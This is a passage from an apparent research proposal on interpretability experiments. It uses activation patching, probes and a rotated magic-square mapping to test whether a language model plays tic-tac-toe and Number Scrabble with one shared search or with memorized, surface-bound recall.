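Neither position contains an immediate win or a threat to block. The researcher would show the model position 1 as a tic-tac-toe board and position 2 as Number Scrabble. Without intervention, the model should answer 8 in Number Scrabble. The researcher would then copy activations from the tic-tac-toe run into the Number Scrabble run and see whether the answer changed to 4. If the copied activations carried only the finished tic-tac-toe answer, the model would be more likely to write "bottom-left", which is not a move in Number Scrabble.

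The experiment also needs patches within each game for comparison. Patches between tic-tac-toe boards often worked in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, but if patches within Number Scrabble failed, a failure between the games would not show that the model uses a different procedure for each. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes a way to choose where to patch, by replacing activations for longer and longer stretches of the prompt at each layer to see how information moves towards the answer.

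*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) comes closest to this design, but uses simple sequences instead of games. Shan tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct represents "next" and "previous" in the same way for numbers, letters and binary strings. Shan took the difference between the activations for "previous" and "next" on a number, added it to a run that asked for the next letter, and checked whether the answer moved towards the previous letter. Of 36 combinations of wording, sequence and operation, only one passed every test. Many never got this intervention because the model did not answer the original questions reliably, so the result isn't evidence that the other 35 lacked a shared mechanism. These failures do suggest that the games experiment should use only positions the model plays correctly in both forms.

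Shan also chose the layers using one set of data and tested the result on another, and the games experiment would need the same separation. The magic square has eight orientations, and nobody knows which one, if any, a model uses. If the model represented the square upside down, the patch from position 1 would change its answer to 6 instead of 4. The researcher should use half of the pairs to find the orientation and the other half to test it. Since Iago's directions matched Othello's only after a rotation, the researcher should also try fitting a rotation to the first half.

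The three explanations of good play, along with the possibility of two separate searches, lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Patch between the games | Representations of later moves |
|---|---|---|
| One shared search | changes the move, perhaps only after a rotation | present in both games, and work when copied across |
| A separate search for each game | has little effect without a rotation | present in both games |
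| Recall tied to the surface form | has no more effect than an unrelated patch | absent |
| Translation, then recall | changes the move once translation is complete | absent |

The last column matters because a patch can carry over just from the model representing both games' boards the same way. To test for later moves, the researcher would train a probe on tic-tac-toe to read the opponent's best reply to a move the model is considering, then apply it to Number Scrabble. Changing that reply in the activations should then change the model's choice. The test should include positions where simple rules fail, since a player can find both winning moves in the example by counting open lines. The researcher should also read the middle layers, in case later layers override what the model has worked out.

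As with Othello and Iago, a rotation that works would not show whether the model uses one search for both games or two similar copies. The researcher would also have to disable parts of the network and compare how much performance drops in each game, using positions of equal difficulty.

Silent translation is the hardest problem to control for. A model that writes out its reasoning may draw the grid, so the first patches should come before any written reasoning. Researchers could then use probes trained on ordinary boards to check whether the number prompt produces an internal representation of a board. If it does, they could edit that representation, for example by marking the bottom-left square as taken while the prompt still lists 4 as available. A model that relies on the representation should stop choosing 4. This would show that the model translates the game into a board, but it could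 still be searching on that board.

A better control is to use a game that the model can't translate into one it already knows. The researcher could invent a game with nine items and an unfamiliar list of winning triples, then describe it once as a story about lamps and once as a story about roads. The model would have no remembered strategy for either version. If it played both well, and its representations of later moves still worked when copied from one version to the other, shared search would be a much better explanation than recall.

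A small change to Number Scrabble allows the same check. If 3, 4 and 8 together no longer win, and the matching line on the tic-tac-toe board no longer counts, the forks in both example positions disappear. A model that still strongly preferred 4 in the first position and 8 in the second would be relying on memorized tic-tac-toe, even if every patch between the two games worked.
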